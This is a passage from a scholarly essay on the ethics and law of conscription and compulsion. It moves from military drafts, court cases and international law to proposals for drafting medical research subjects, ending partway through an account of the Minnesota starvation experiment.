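This is a serious problem for Rand's claim about free countries, since few wars are more clearly defensive. Rand might have blamed corruption, and in August 2023 Zelensky did dismiss the heads of every regional recruiting office after inspectors uncovered bribery. By the end of 2024 prosecutors had also opened more than 100,000 cases against soldiers for desertion or absence. But corruption cannot be the whole explanation, because a man may love his country, trust his commanders and still not want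 to fight in a trench. A larger bonus would have attracted more men, but Ukraine already depended on foreign money to pay its ordinary bills. Ukraine had a good claim to meet the first three clauses.

Ukraine did worse on the fourth clause. In 2024 its parliament dropped a proposal to let soldiers go home after three years, so people who had joined in the first week of the war had no date on which they could leave. This probably discouraged others from volunteering. It also left the earliest volunteers with the heaviest burden, while men who had waited at home might never be called. A larger draft with fixed terms could have relieved those volunteers by compelling more people and demanding less of each. The fourth clause does not settle whether the number of people compelled matters more than how much is demanded of each.

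## What does the law let states compel, and how far has the draft been stretched?

A state can legally draft its own adult citizens without meeting the necessity condition. It need not show that volunteers have run short, or even that its war is lawful. The few limits on compulsion mostly protect captives, conscientious objectors and the subjects of experiments. Courts have also relied on the draft when deciding whether a state may compel civilians, sometimes with terrible results.

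### Military service and the ban on forced labour

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1865, forbids slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for crime. In 1917 Congress ordered men aged 21 to 30 to register for the First World War draft, and several who refused argued that the draft was servitude. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918). Chief Justice White reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress raise armies, that an army needs men, and that a power Congress could use only with each citizen's consent would not be a power. He answered the objection that compulsory service has no place in a free country by saying that a just government's duty to its citizens comes with a "reciprocal obligation" on them to fight when needed.

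White gave hardly any argument for that obligation, because he thought the practice of states made one unnecessary. He listed more than thirty countries with compulsory service and cited the early constitutions of at least nine American states. Pennsylvania's, from 1776, comes closest to giving a reason. It states that everyone has a right to protection and must therefore pay a share of its cost and serve in person when necessary, "or an equivalent thereto". This is the fair-play argument, but it let people who could pay avoid serving, which the 1917 law did not.

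White's only answer to the Thirteenth Amendment objection was that the Court could not conceive how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could be servitude. This is unconvincing, because a state can enforce even a noble duty in a way that amounts to servitude. *Conscription*, an encyclopedia entry on American constitutional law, says that the draft's legality is well settled but "has not been settled well". The entry also treats it as an open question whether Congress could conscript people for civilian purposes.

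The Court had begun to answer this question in *Butler v. Perry* (1916), which upheld a Florida law that made able-bodied men work on the roads for six days a year, find a substitute or pay three dollars. The justices thought the Thirteenth Amendment was not meant to abolish duties owed to the state, such as service in the army or on a jury. The state could therefore compel civilian work on the same legal grounds as the draft, but this work was short, safe and easy to buy out of. Compelling a year of dangerous laboratory work would go much further.

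International law reaches the same result through a list of exceptions. Article 8 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that most states have joined, bans slavery, servitude and forced labour. But four kinds of service do not count as forced labour under the article, whose text appears in a collection of treaty provisions called *Slavery, Servitude and Forced Labour*:

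1. work normally required of people whom a court has detained or conditionally released,
2. military service, and any substitute service that the law requires of conscientious objectors,
3. service demanded in an emergency or calamity that threatens the life or well-being of the community, and
4. normal civil obligations.

The third exception is the broadest. It depends on danger and isn't limited to soldiers or citizens. A government could presumably use it to make a tourist fill sandbags during a flood. It might also use it to make computer scientists help stop a dangerous AI system, though no court seems to have considered such a case.

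### Why experiments are different

Article 7 of the Covenant forbids torture, cruel treatment, and medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without their free consent. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. The state may suspend the ban on forced labour, but not Article 7 or the bans on slavery and servitude. A government may therefore compel more work as an emergency worsens, but it may never experiment on people without their consent.

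The amount of risk doesn't explain this. In a deadly epidemic, a government could order a nurse to work on an infectious ward where she has a one in a hundred chance of dying. It could not order her to test a new vaccine that carries a one in ten thousand chance, even if the test would save more lives than her nursing. Someone who accepts the danger argument may find it absurd that the state can impose the larger risk but not the smaller.

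One reason for the distinction is that a nurse uses her own skill and judgment and can protect herself while she works, whereas the subject of an experiment mainly provides a body to be acted on. Another is that researchers often don't know how large the risk is, which is why they run the experiment. The history probably matters more. The Covenant's drafters, writing after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners, put the ban in the same article as the ban on torture because they didn't trust governments to decide when an experiment was worth it.

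The distinction between work and experiment would be hard to apply to an emulation. Solving an AI safety problem for its operator would be work, but if the operator altered the emulation's memory between attempts to see which version did best, the same task would also be an experiment.

### Refusing to kill

Conscientious objectors have won a right that the Covenant doesn't mention directly. In 2001 the Armenian army called up Vahan Bayatyan, an eighteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness. He refused to serve but offered to do civilian work. Armenia had no civilian service at the time, and its courts eventually sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, of which he served about ten months.

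The forced-labour exception in the European Convention on Human Rights, much like the Covenant's, mentions objectors only "in countries where they are recognised". European judges had long read this as letting each country decide whether to recognise them. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights rejected that reading by sixteen votes to one. It held that the exception only defines forced labour and does not limit the separate right to freedom of religion. The Court found that imprisoning Bayatyan was not necessary in a democratic society, because nearly all the other member states had found ways to accommodate objectors and Armenia had promised to do so when it joined the Council of Europe.

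UN human rights bodies have derived the same right from Article 18 of the Covenant, which protects conscience and which no state may suspend, even in an emergency. Some states still don't recognise the right, and it doesn't extend to selective objectors, though they may have some protection if they flee abroad. The European Union's highest court held in 2020 that if an army repeatedly and systematically commits war crimes, its conscripts can be assumed to face having to take part, and punishment for refusing to serve is strongly presumed to be persecution.

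These rights protect people from having to kill, but nobody has a legal right to refuse military service because of the risk of being killed. A state may still require objectors to do civilian service.

### Drafting citizens and drafting captives

The law is much stricter about people whom a state has captured or whose land it occupies. Armies once routinely forced prisoners of war to change sides. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 restricted the practice, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 made it a grave breach to compel a prisoner or a protected civilian to serve in hostile forces. The International Criminal Court can now try it as a war crime. According to a 2019 UN report, Russia had conscripted at least 18,000 men from occupied Crimea.

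Prieto Rudolphy's law review article *War and Coercion* (2024) asks whether this difference makes moral sense. Ukraine, which is fighting a lawful war of self-defence, would commit a war crime if it forced a Russian prisoner to fight for it, while Russia commits no crime under international law when it drafts its own citizens to fight an unlawful war of aggression. Prieto Rudolphy thinks that anyone defending these rules would have to show that it matters greatly who does the compelling and not at all what the war is for.

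She rejects the second claim with an example. One person points a gun at a neighbour who beats and starves his dog, and forces him to give the dog up. Another forces a neighbour at gunpoint to give money to a dog-fighting ring. Perhaps both act wrongly, but the second is surely worse, because he makes his victim take part in something wrong. In the same way, it is worse to force someone into an illegal war than into a legal one, whoever does the forcing. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a draft for a legal war is permissible, since the person who rescued the dog may also have acted wrongly.

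The first claim is more plausible, and Prieto Rudolphy examines several reasons for it. One is that captives make bad soldiers, but that would make drafting them foolish rather than criminal. Another is that wars end sooner if soldiers surrender more readily, which they will do if they know their captors can't make them fight. This is a good reason to forbid drafting prisoners of war, but it doesn't explain why the rule also covers civilians in occupied territory, who haven't surrendered. The aim of shortening wars may also count against letting states draft their own citizens, since a government that can do so may be able to fight for longer.

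#### Loyalty and vulnerability

The Red Cross explains the rule by the distress and dishonour of being made to fight one's own country. But Prieto Rudolphy points out that loyalty can be misplaced. A Russian prisoner's loyalty is to a state waging an aggressive war, and it is strange for international law to protect that. The argument also doesn't cover a stateless prisoner, or one who hates his government, though forcing either into the enemy's army would seem just as wrong. The argument from loyalty is stronger when the loyalty is to particular people. A man whose brother is in the opposing trench has a special complaint, but he would have the same complaint if his own state drafted him to fight against his brother in a civil war.

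The best reason is that captives are defenceless. A government that drafts its own citizens may have to answer to them or their parents at the next election, and there is evidence that democracies choose strategies that keep their own casualties low. Nobody votes on behalf of foreign prisoners, so a general would be tempted to send them across a minefield first. Captives' consent also means little. The Israeli army once used Palestinian residents to warn suspects it was about to arrest, on condition that the residents consented and faced no danger. Israel's Supreme Court ruled this unlawful in 2005, partly because a resident facing an occupying army was unlikely to be able to consent freely.

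Prieto Rudolphy accepts that compelling captives is usually worse than compelling citizens, because captives are more vulnerable. But she argues that this can't justify drafting citizens, just as harming an adult isn't permissible merely because harming a child is worse. Some citizens are also nearly as defenceless as captives. A dictator has little to fear from voters, and a state might treat men from a despised minority or its own prisons as expendable troops.

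Her point about dictators suggests that nationality is a rough substitute for a more important test, whether the people who decide to impose a risk have to answer to those who bear it. If that is what matters, conscription by a democracy is easier to defend than conscription by a dictatorship, and an emulation that exists only on its operator's computers would be in a captive's position whatever the nationality of the person it was copied from.

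#### What citizens owe and captives don't

The remaining reason is that citizens owe their state military service and foreigners don't. Prieto Rudolphy thinks this argument has two faults. First, the usual theories of political obligation also apply to foreigners. If people must support just institutions, or must repay the benefits of a peaceful world, then everyone has some duty to help defeat an aggressor. A Russian prisoner might then have a duty to fight for Ukraine, and Ukraine would only be enforcing it. Second, these theories assume that a state is reasonably just to its members. Real states treat some citizens badly and often draft the ones they treat worst, who may owe no more than a foreigner does.

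Prieto Rudolphy concludes that the rules are morally incoherent because they forbid one wrong and permit a very similar one. She would keep the protection for captives, prohibit states from drafting anyone to fight in a war, and make it a war crime to draft people for a war of aggression. She accepts that some citizens have a duty to fight. But a government can't tell which ones, so any draft is likely to violate the rights of many others.

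Her case is strongest against drafts for aggressive wars. The general ban is more doubtful, because the states most likely to obey it would tend to be the ones acting lawfully. Prieto Rudolphy calls this worry overblown because a ban would only make a lawful war more expensive. Ukraine's experience suggests otherwise, since even a large bonus attracted few young men. She allows that an emergency threatening a state's existence might be an exception, but she doesn't think laws should be written for exceptional cases that governments are likely to abuse. Her worry about abuse is reasonable for most governments, but it does little to help a country that is about to be conquered.

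Her first criticism of political obligation also applies to the danger argument. A Russian prisoner of war could save Ukrainian lives as well as a Ukrainian conscript could. Anyone who thinks danger alone justifies the draft must either accept that Ukraine may conscript its prisoners of war or explain what protects them. The most natural explanation is that captors can't be trusted with such power, which has nothing to do with what the prisoner owes.

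Resident foreigners fall between the two groups. The United States drafted permanent residents during the Korean and Vietnam wars, and *War and Coercion* reports that it is still unclear whether customary international law forbids this.

### From the army to the vaccine

In 1902, during a smallpox outbreak, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered adults to be vaccinated if they had not been recently. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that earlier vaccinations had made him and his son ill, and a court fined him five dollars. He appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him seven to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice Harlan wrote that a man's liberty has limits, because his country can compel him, whatever his wishes or religious convictions, to join its army and risk being shot in its defence.

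Harlan seems to have thought that a state that may impose a greater burden on someone may also impose a lesser one. But a power given for one purpose doesn't extend to every smaller imposition, which is why Locke's officer could not take the soldier's penny. The comparison works here only because the purposes are similar. An epidemic, like an invasion, threatens everyone in the town, and one person's refusal puts others in danger.

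Most of what makes the draft hard to justify was missing from Jacobson's case. He didn't have to kill anyone or leave home, the vaccine would have protected him too, and the only penalty for refusing was a fine. Harlan suggested that the law would not apply to someone whose health the vaccine would seriously damage. The Court reached a reasonable result by using a very demanding duty to support a mild one.

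Thirteen years later, the government in turn cited Jacobson's case to defend the draft in the *Selective Draft Law Cases*, arguing that a state may restrain people's liberty for the sake of everyone else's. But Harlan had taken the power to draft for granted, so his opinion was weak evidence that the power existed.

### From the vaccine to the operating table

Carrie Buck was eighteen when a Virginia institution for people it called feeble-minded decided to sterilise her. Her foster family had sent her away after she became pregnant. She said a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Virginia argued that Buck, her mother and her baby were all mentally deficient, and that the state should stop Buck from having more children. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one.

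Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had been wounded three times in the Civil War, gave the draft as his main reason for allowing forced sterilization. Since "the public welfare may call upon the best citizens for their lives", he thought it would be strange if the state could not ask a smaller sacrifice of people he saw as already a burden on it. He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

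Holmes kept almost nothing from the case for the draft except the idea that a state may sacrifice some people's interests for the general good. There was no invasion or epidemic, and nobody would have died if Buck had had another child. Her sterilization was also permanent, whereas a draft ends when the war does. The state drafts men it considers especially fit to defend it, and they can often expect honour and a pension afterwards, but Virginia chose Buck because it considered her worth less than other people.

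The danger and fair-play arguments base a draftee's duty on the people he can save or the protection he has had. Holmes didn't mention any duty that Buck owed. He compared only the size of the sacrifices, and that comparison could justify nearly anything short of death. The state also had its facts wrong. The historian Paul Lombardo later found school records showing that Buck's daughter, the supposed third generation of deficiency, had made the honour roll. Virginia sterilised about 8,000 people under its law. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision.

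### The doctors' trial at Nuremberg

In 1946 and 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried twenty-three people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The researchers had frozen prisoners, deprived them of air and infected them with typhus and malaria, and many had died. The chief defendant, Karl Brandt, had been Hitler's doctor.

Brandt's lawyer, Robert Servatius, defended the experiments as a hard necessity of the state. He argued that the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake, and that a wartime government had already sacrificed hundreds of thousands of people to save its own soldiers, despite the Hague rules. He also quoted the soldier in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who thinks that if the king's cause is wrong, his men's obedience clears them of the crime. Gerhard Rose, another defendant, argued that experiments on malaria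 and typhus served humanity and had nothing to do with politics.

In the quotation from *Henry V*, the soldier corresponds to the doctor, not the prisoner. At most it might excuse Brandt for obeying, as Vitoria's soldier could obey with a clear conscience. It doesn't show that the state could require anything of the prisoners used in the experiments. To show that, the defence had to claim that a government may sacrifice prisoners to save soldiers much as it sacrifices some soldiers to save others. That argument shares only the danger with the case for the draft. Many of the prisoners were foreigners whom Germany had captured or deported, so they owed it nothing, and even conscripting them would have been a crime. The prisoners had no chance to fight back or hide, and often no prospect of surviving.

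The tribunal convicted sixteen of the defendants and sentenced seven to death, including Brandt. Its judgment set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent absolutely essential, with no exception for war or national emergency. The fifth forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers are also subjects.

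This rejects the conclusion the defence needed, but it doesn't explain why a state may risk a conscript's life and not a research subject's. Brandt had also helped to run a programme that killed sick and disabled people, and the tribunal declined to decide whether a state could validly pass a law allowing this for its own citizens. It held only that other nations need not recognise a law that permits the murder of defenceless foreigners. This is the same distinction between citizens and captives that Prieto Rudolphy finds so hard to defend.

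### A cousin's bone marrow

In 1978 Robert McFall of Pittsburgh was dying of aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. His best hope was a transplant from a compatible donor. A first test showed that his cousin David Shimp was a good match, but Shimp refused to go further. McFall asked a court to order him to donate.

*McFall v. Shimp* is close to the case of the child in the pond. McFall would probably die without a marrow donation, and Shimp was the only known person who could give it. Donating carried a small risk and some pain, and his marrow would have grown back. If danger alone creates an enforceable duty, Shimp's was far clearer than that of a draftee, who is one of millions who could serve and may be killed. Judge John Flaherty called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not compel the donation, and McFall died about two weeks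 later. Flaherty thought that forcing one person to give up part of his body for another would defeat the sanctity of the individual and set a rule that would have no limits.

Flaherty's decision seems hard to reconcile with the draft, which takes control of a person's whole body rather than some of its marrow. A defender of the draft could point to two real differences. Congress had passed a law to draft soldiers, whereas no legislature had made it a duty to donate marrow, and an army protects the whole community, including the conscript's own family, whereas the transplant would have helped one man. But the first difference is only a reason for judges to wait for a law. The second would disappear if a state set up a compulsory register of marrow donors to serve any resident who fell ill, and chose among suitable donors by lottery. Such a scheme would be fairer than most drafts and would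 hardly ever kill anyone. Flaherty's worry about limits suggests that he would still have objected, because the state would be taking what it needed from inside people's bodies.

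## May people be drafted into research?

A research subject usually doesn't know whom he will help, and he may help nobody, since many experiments fail. A court refused to make David Shimp give marrow to save his cousin, so it seems even less likely that a state may use a healthy man's body for an experiment. But one successful trial can save more people than a battalion can. Since the 1960s, several writers have asked why a state that may draft people to fight may not also draft them into research.

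### McDermott and the draft board

In 1966 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 experiments whose subjects had not understood the risks or did not know they were subjects. As Palmieri recounts in *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Beecher wanted researchers to regulate themselves before outsiders did it for them. The physician Walsh McDermott (1967), in *The Changing Mores of Biomedical Research*, doubted that either kind of regulation would solve the problem. His argument was roughly this:

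1. Society sometimes needs knowledge that researchers can get only by studying people who will gain little or nothing from it themselves.
2. In such cases somebody has to decide against the individual, and from the individual's point of view the decision will be arbitrary.
3. The public tolerates arbitrary decisions if an institution makes them. A jury usually decides on the death penalty, and a local draft board decides who goes to Vietnam.
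4. It tolerates these institutions because people widely agree that society has rights too.
5. People have not reached any such agreement about medical research.
6. So a committee of lawyers, clergymen and doctors cannot take over the investigator's responsibility. He acts alone, and must rely on the public's trust.

The comparison with the draft board seems to count against this conclusion. Congress passed a law to draft men for Vietnam. If the public has not agreed to anything similar for research, that is a reason to ask the subjects for permission rather than let a doctor choose for them. McDermott admitted that his view was paternalistic and compared the investigator to a parent. But parents are supposed to decide for their child's sake, and in McDermott's hardest cases the investigator decides for the sake of other people.

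The trust didn't last either. In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had been studying about 400 black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years. It had not told them their diagnosis and had left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure.

McDermott had a stronger argument when he accused his own society of hypocrisy. In the 1964 Helsinki Declaration, the world's medical associations had told doctors to put their own patient first, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just issued similar rules. Yet everyone expected new treatments, and McDermott thought that, at least since the yellow fever studies in Havana around 1900, some of the most valuable knowledge had come from experiments that did not put the subject first. Anyone who wants both complete protection for subjects and the fastest possible progress has to say which matters more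 when the two conflict.

### Jonas: the soldier acts, the subject is acted on

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that protecting research subjects mattered more than progress. In "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969), he argued that experiments are troubling because they treat a person as a thing, not because they use people as a means, which people do to each other all the time. The subject does nothing that matters in itself, and his body is there only as a sample of other bodies. When the President's Council on Bioethics discussed the essay in *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2002), its chairman, Leon Kass, pointed to Jonas's contrast between the research subject and the conscript, who is also under orders but still acts and understands what he is doing.

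This explains some of the difference between being drafted into an army and into an experiment, but it is a difference of degree. An infantryman may spend a week in a dugout under shellfire, able only to endure it, while a subject in a diet study may have to exercise, keep a diary and resist temptation for months.

Jonas thought the draft was hard to justify. In wartime, he wrote, a society sets aside the usual balance between public needs and individual rights, and lets some of its members run a far greater risk than others while everyone else accepts the benefit. He doubted that ordinary moral ideas could justify this, and thought that people justify it only by appeal to a supreme emergency. Medical research lies between war and the ordinary dealings that a social contract covers. It seldom decides whether a society survives, and it seldom requires as much of a subject as war requires of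 a soldier, but it still requires more than the social contract normally allows society to take. For Jonas, the draft was itself an exception, so it could not justify compelling people to take part in ordinary research.

#### What counts as an emergency

Jonas argued that society could usually do without a given line of research, although doctors often said it could not. If a disease keeps killing people at its normal rate, society can still flourish in every way, though the disease is terrible for those who have it. He thought weakening the moral values that protect individuals would do more harm, because without them even the greatest medical advances would not be worth having.

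Jonas allowed an exception for an unchecked epidemic, and perhaps for chronic malaria where it weakens a whole people. He called such a catastrophe "the analogue to a state of war" and thought it may call for measures that would otherwise be forbidden, but he added that this exception could not serve as a precedent. The Washington Examiner's *Stem Cells and Torture* (2009) takes him to mean that a society facing an acute epidemic might have to conscript research subjects.

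It is hard to see how he could guarantee that. He could reasonably insist that drafting subjects during a plague would not justify drafting them to study arthritis. But if the plague justifies it because society's survival is at stake, any other threat to society's survival might justify it too. The essay on torture illustrates the risk. Its author starts from an exception that Jonas made for medical research and argues that a captured terrorist who conceals plans for an imminent attack is the political equivalent of an acute epidemic. He says he would himself authorise slapping the man and depriving him of sleep.

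Jonas's test also concerns whether society can carry on, not how many people will die. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, more than the Second World War did in total, and the country carries on. Someone who accepts the danger argument will think the deaths matter more than whether society can carry on. On that view, an ordinary disease could be a better reason for compulsion than many wars have been, provided that the subjects' contribution would save lives.

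#### Who should go first

Jonas thought that even asking for volunteers is a mild kind of conscription, because a request from a doctor or a respected scientist carries moral pressure. He therefore considered consent necessary but not enough, and wanted the subject to share the experiment's purpose so fully that it became his own cause. He thought scientists should volunteer first, followed by the people who best understand the research and are freest to refuse, with the poor, the sick and the captive last. He also held that patients should take part only in studies of their own disease, and that nobody should experiment on an unconscious patient, because "utter helplessness demands utter protection".

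This is nearly the reverse of what usually happens in research. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, said that researchers are tempted to use whoever is handy, and that "nobody is handier than the desperate man". It is also nearly the reverse of military practice, since armies mostly draft the young, and the American draft during the Vietnam War let off many of the people who understood the war best.

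Fethe (1993), in *Beyond voluntary consent*, agrees with Jonas that people have no duty to volunteer outside widespread medical emergencies. But he argues that giving priority to people who identify with the project does little to strengthen their consent and may weaken it. A person devoted to a cause may, for example, stop weighing the risks. Two cases mentioned at the Council's meeting fit this worry, and the men in both understood the research as well as anyone could. Jesse Lazear, a young doctor on the yellow fever expedition to Havana, died as an experimental subject. The surgeon William Halsted tested cocaine as an anaesthetic on himself and his colleagues. He became an addict, and several of the colleagues died.

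Jonas could reply that a scientist who takes a foolish risk for his own cause has at least not sacrificed somebody else. That seems right for Lazear but less convincing for Halsted's colleagues, because a junior doctor may find it hard to refuse a famous surgeon. Perhaps the best test is how easily someone could say no, and enthusiasm for the project is only a rough guide to that.

### Is taking part a duty?

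People who think everyone should take part in research often appeal to a debt that patients owe to earlier subjects. Nearly every treatment in a modern hospital works as well as it does because doctors tried it on someone else first. Jonas denied that this creates a debt to society. In his view, patients can be grateful to the people who took part, but their participation was a gift, and it gives society no right to demand the same from others.

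H. M. Evans, a British philosopher of medicine, argues in *Should patients be allowed to veto their participation in clinical research?* (2004) that the state should take away patients' right to refuse to join a trial. He says he first made up the argument to provoke his students, then found to his dismay that he could not refute it. He argues that patients in a public health service benefit from research on past patients, so they should help future patients in the same way. He compares this duty to income tax. Everyone wants the hospitals and law courts that taxes pay for, but the system would collapse if people could choose whether to pay, so the state makes them pay.

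Evans also makes the fair-play argument, but limits it so tightly that the usual complaint about its burden nearly disappears. His duty is legally enforceable, but it applies only to patients who have asked for treatment, when doctors do not know which available treatment is best and everyone in the trial will receive an active one. A patient then faces no more expected risk than he would have otherwise. A computer, rather than a doctor, picks his treatment, and he may not know which one he has received until the trial ends.

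But two treatments can be equally good at keeping people alive and differ in ways that matter to the patient. In the 1970s American surgeons compared removing a woman's whole breast with removing only the tumour, and survival turned out to be the same. Many women cared a great deal about which operation they had, and the surgeons struggled at first to find enough who would let chance decide. If the state had removed the women's right to refuse, a random number would have determined which of them lost a breast, and the surgeons' uncertainty about survival would not have made this fair.

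Evans also points out that treatment for childhood cancer improved faster than treatment for adult cancer, partly because so many children took part in trials. This is good evidence that broad participation speeds up research, but poor evidence for forcing people to take part, because the children's parents agreed to the trials.

#### Harris and the public good

John Harris, who had invented the organ lottery thirty years earlier, argued in "Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty" (2005) that people should take part in research because they have a duty to prevent serious harm to others when the burden on them is reasonable, and because it is unfair to accept the benefits of research without contributing. He had in mind studies whose risks and burdens are modest compared with their likely benefits. He saw the duty as primarily moral, but thought the state could in principle enforce it, as it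 enforces jury service, if compulsion were a last resort.

Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer gave a different reason in "The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research" (2009). They treat medical knowledge as a public good: everyone can use it whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. They argued that people have a duty to support such goods, and so should take part in well-designed studies with reasonable risks unless they have a good reason not to. They wanted to change the common view that taking part is charity, so that people would feel they needed a reason to refuse, but they did not want the law to require participation.

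Critics have mostly attacked the step from a general duty to help others to a duty to be a research subject. Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple replied to Harris in 2007 that people must help others and do their share, but may choose when and how. A woman who teaches adults to read at weekends and gives money to a hospital may be doing as much as a woman who takes part in a drug trial. Iain Brassington argued in the same year that none of Harris's arguments establishes the duty, though he did not deny that some other argument might. A similar objection could be made to Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer. Taxes already pay for much medical research, and a citizen may reasonably ask why she should also contribute with her body. In a country where some people cannot afford the resulting drugs, the treatment may not be a public good even if the knowledge is.

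This objection is weaker when money can't substitute for participation. If everyone contributed only money, nobody would learn whether a vaccine worked, because researchers would have no one to test it on. So the duty to be a subject becomes clearer as volunteers become scarcer, just as Hobbes thought the duty to fight became clearer once the commonwealth needed everyone who could bear arms.

Robert Steel's "Compulsory Research in Learning Health Care" (2022) argues that health systems that routinely study their own patients to improve care should not have to limit compulsory research to studies with minimal risk. A comparison with conscription cannot by itself show that the limit should rise. The limit looks arbitrary beside the risks that states require soldiers to take, but those requirements may themselves be unjustified.

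### Proposals for a draft

The philosopher Chris Herrera went further than Harris in "Universal Compulsory Service in Medical Research" (2003). He proposed taking seriously a system in which a lottery would choose research subjects from nearly the whole population and the law would compel them to serve. Because the duty would cover medical research in general, a conscript could face risks that he would otherwise have avoided, unlike Evans's patients, who needed treatment anyway.

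A lottery has one advantage over the present system. Healthy people who volunteer for early drug trials are often students or unemployed, because they need the money. If the sons and daughters of judges and ministers were as likely to be in the next trial as anyone else, the authorities would probably monitor its safety more closely. But a state could also protect poor volunteers without compelling anyone, by supervising trials more strictly and properly compensating people who are injured.

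In *Should Participation in Vaccine Clinical Trials be Mandated?*, Sheehy and Meyer (2012) consider a legal duty to take part in vaccine trials. No animal model reliably predicts whether a vaccine will work in humans, so healthy people have to try it, and the number willing to do so had been falling for decades. Sheehy and Meyer compare compulsory trials to organ donation schemes that presume consent, to jury service and to military conscription. They think conscription is the closest comparison, since in both cases a person has little choice and faces risks he cannot control for the good of society. They think the acceptable risk depends on the disease, so society would not accept serious complications to prevent the common cold, but might accept them if a very deadly infection were spreading fast.

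An invented example suggests how strong the case for drafting research subjects could be. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 30,000 people, each with a one in 10,000 chance of dying from the vaccine, and the vaccine will go on to save 30,000 lives, or one per subject. In the lottery example about the invaded country, 500,000 conscripts prevented 400,000 deaths, or 0.8 per conscript, and each ran an 8 per cent risk of death, 800 times the risk to a vaccine subject. If only the number of lives saved and the size of the risk mattered, anyone who would conscript the soldiers should conscript the vaccine subjects first.

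But the example assumes that researchers know the risk, and Sheehy and Meyer say that researchers often cannot quantify it in early trials. In 2006 a company in London gave six healthy men a new antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours all six were critically ill and several of their organs began to fail, though all survived. Armies also misjudge risk, but nobody can honestly tell the first person to take a new drug that his risk is one in 10,000. The limit on how much a rescuer must risk is therefore hard to apply to him.

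Sheehy and Meyer's case for compulsion also depends on ruling out higher pay. They report the common view that "danger money" clouds people's judgment of risk. That concern is a strange reason to prefer a draft, which overrides people's judgment. If the necessity condition requires an army to offer decent pay before it conscripts anyone, it should require the same of a vaccine developer.

In the end Sheehy and Meyer reject compulsory trials, because forced enrolment would undermine the public trust that health services need. They prefer "mandated choice", under which the law would require everyone to say in advance whether they are willing to take part. Researchers could then recruit quickly from those who said yes. Germany's letters to young men about military service now work in much the same way. Requiring people to answer a question is a mild form of compulsion, and the answers would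 show whether volunteers are scarce because people are unwilling or because nobody has asked them.

#### Covid-19 and the missing shortage

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether the vaccine protects them. The New York Review of Books reported that Julian Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson, both at Oxford, had suggested that elderly residents of nursing homes could be the first subjects. Jonas would have placed such people among the last to be recruited. Someone might disagree, since an old person who wants to do something useful with her last years is not necessarily helpless. But she depends on the staff around her and may be afraid to disappoint them.

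The campaign group 1Day Sooner collected the names of more than 38,000 people who said they were willing to be infected with COVID-19. The first study, in London, began in March 2021 and needed only 36 volunteers, aged 18 to 30. About half of them became infected, and none became seriously ill. By the time it began, the first vaccines were already in use, after ordinary trials with tens of thousands of volunteers each.

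Covid-19, the worst pandemic in a century, was the kind of unchecked epidemic for which Jonas made his exception, but enough people volunteered for research that no government had to draft subjects. This is limited evidence, because most of the volunteers were at low risk from the disease, and a more lethal virus might attract fewer.

#### Trials that people cannot easily refuse

A government can pressure patients to join research without drafting them. In the 1990s American surgeons were increasingly treating severe emphysema by removing part of the lung. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, stopped paying for the operation except for patients who joined a national trial, where they had an even chance of not having surgery. The trial enrolled 1,218 patients. About 8 per cent of those assigned to surgery died within 90 days, compared with about 1 per cent of the others.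 Surgery helped some kinds of patient and was especially dangerous for others, and without the trial doctors might have taken much longer to find out which.

The law professor Lars Noah discussed how far such pressure may go in "Coerced Participation in Clinical Trials" (2010), whose subtitle refers to conscripting human research subjects. Medicare's rule doesn't seem to be conscription. A patient who refused the trial lost public funding for an operation that nobody had shown to be safe, whereas someone who refuses the draft can go to prison. But a patient who believed that surgery was her last hope may not have felt free to refuse, and Jonas would have said that her desperation made her easy to recruit.

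### Experiments on men already in service

No country seems to have adopted a general draft of research subjects like Herrera's. But states have experimented on people they had already drafted or enlisted. Three American cases differ mainly in what the men could refuse.

#### The Minnesota starvation experiment

During the Second World War the United States sent about 12,000 conscientious objectors to Civilian Public Service camps, where they did unpaid work such as fighting forest fires and staffing mental hospitals. In 1944 Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted to learn how relief workers should feed the starving people of Europe. He circulated a leaflet in the camps with the question "Will you starve that they be better fed?" More than 200 men applied, and Keys chose 36.

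For the first 12 weeks the men ate normally. For the next 24 weeks they received about half the calories they needed, mostly as potatoes, turnips, bread and macaroni, while walking 22 miles a week. They lost about a quarter of their weight. They became depressed, irritable and obsessed with food, and some collected cookbooks. One man cut off three of his fingers with an axe and could not say afterwards whether he had meant to. He asked to stay in the study. Keys excluded the results of four men who had broken the diet or fallen ill, and gradually refed the rest.

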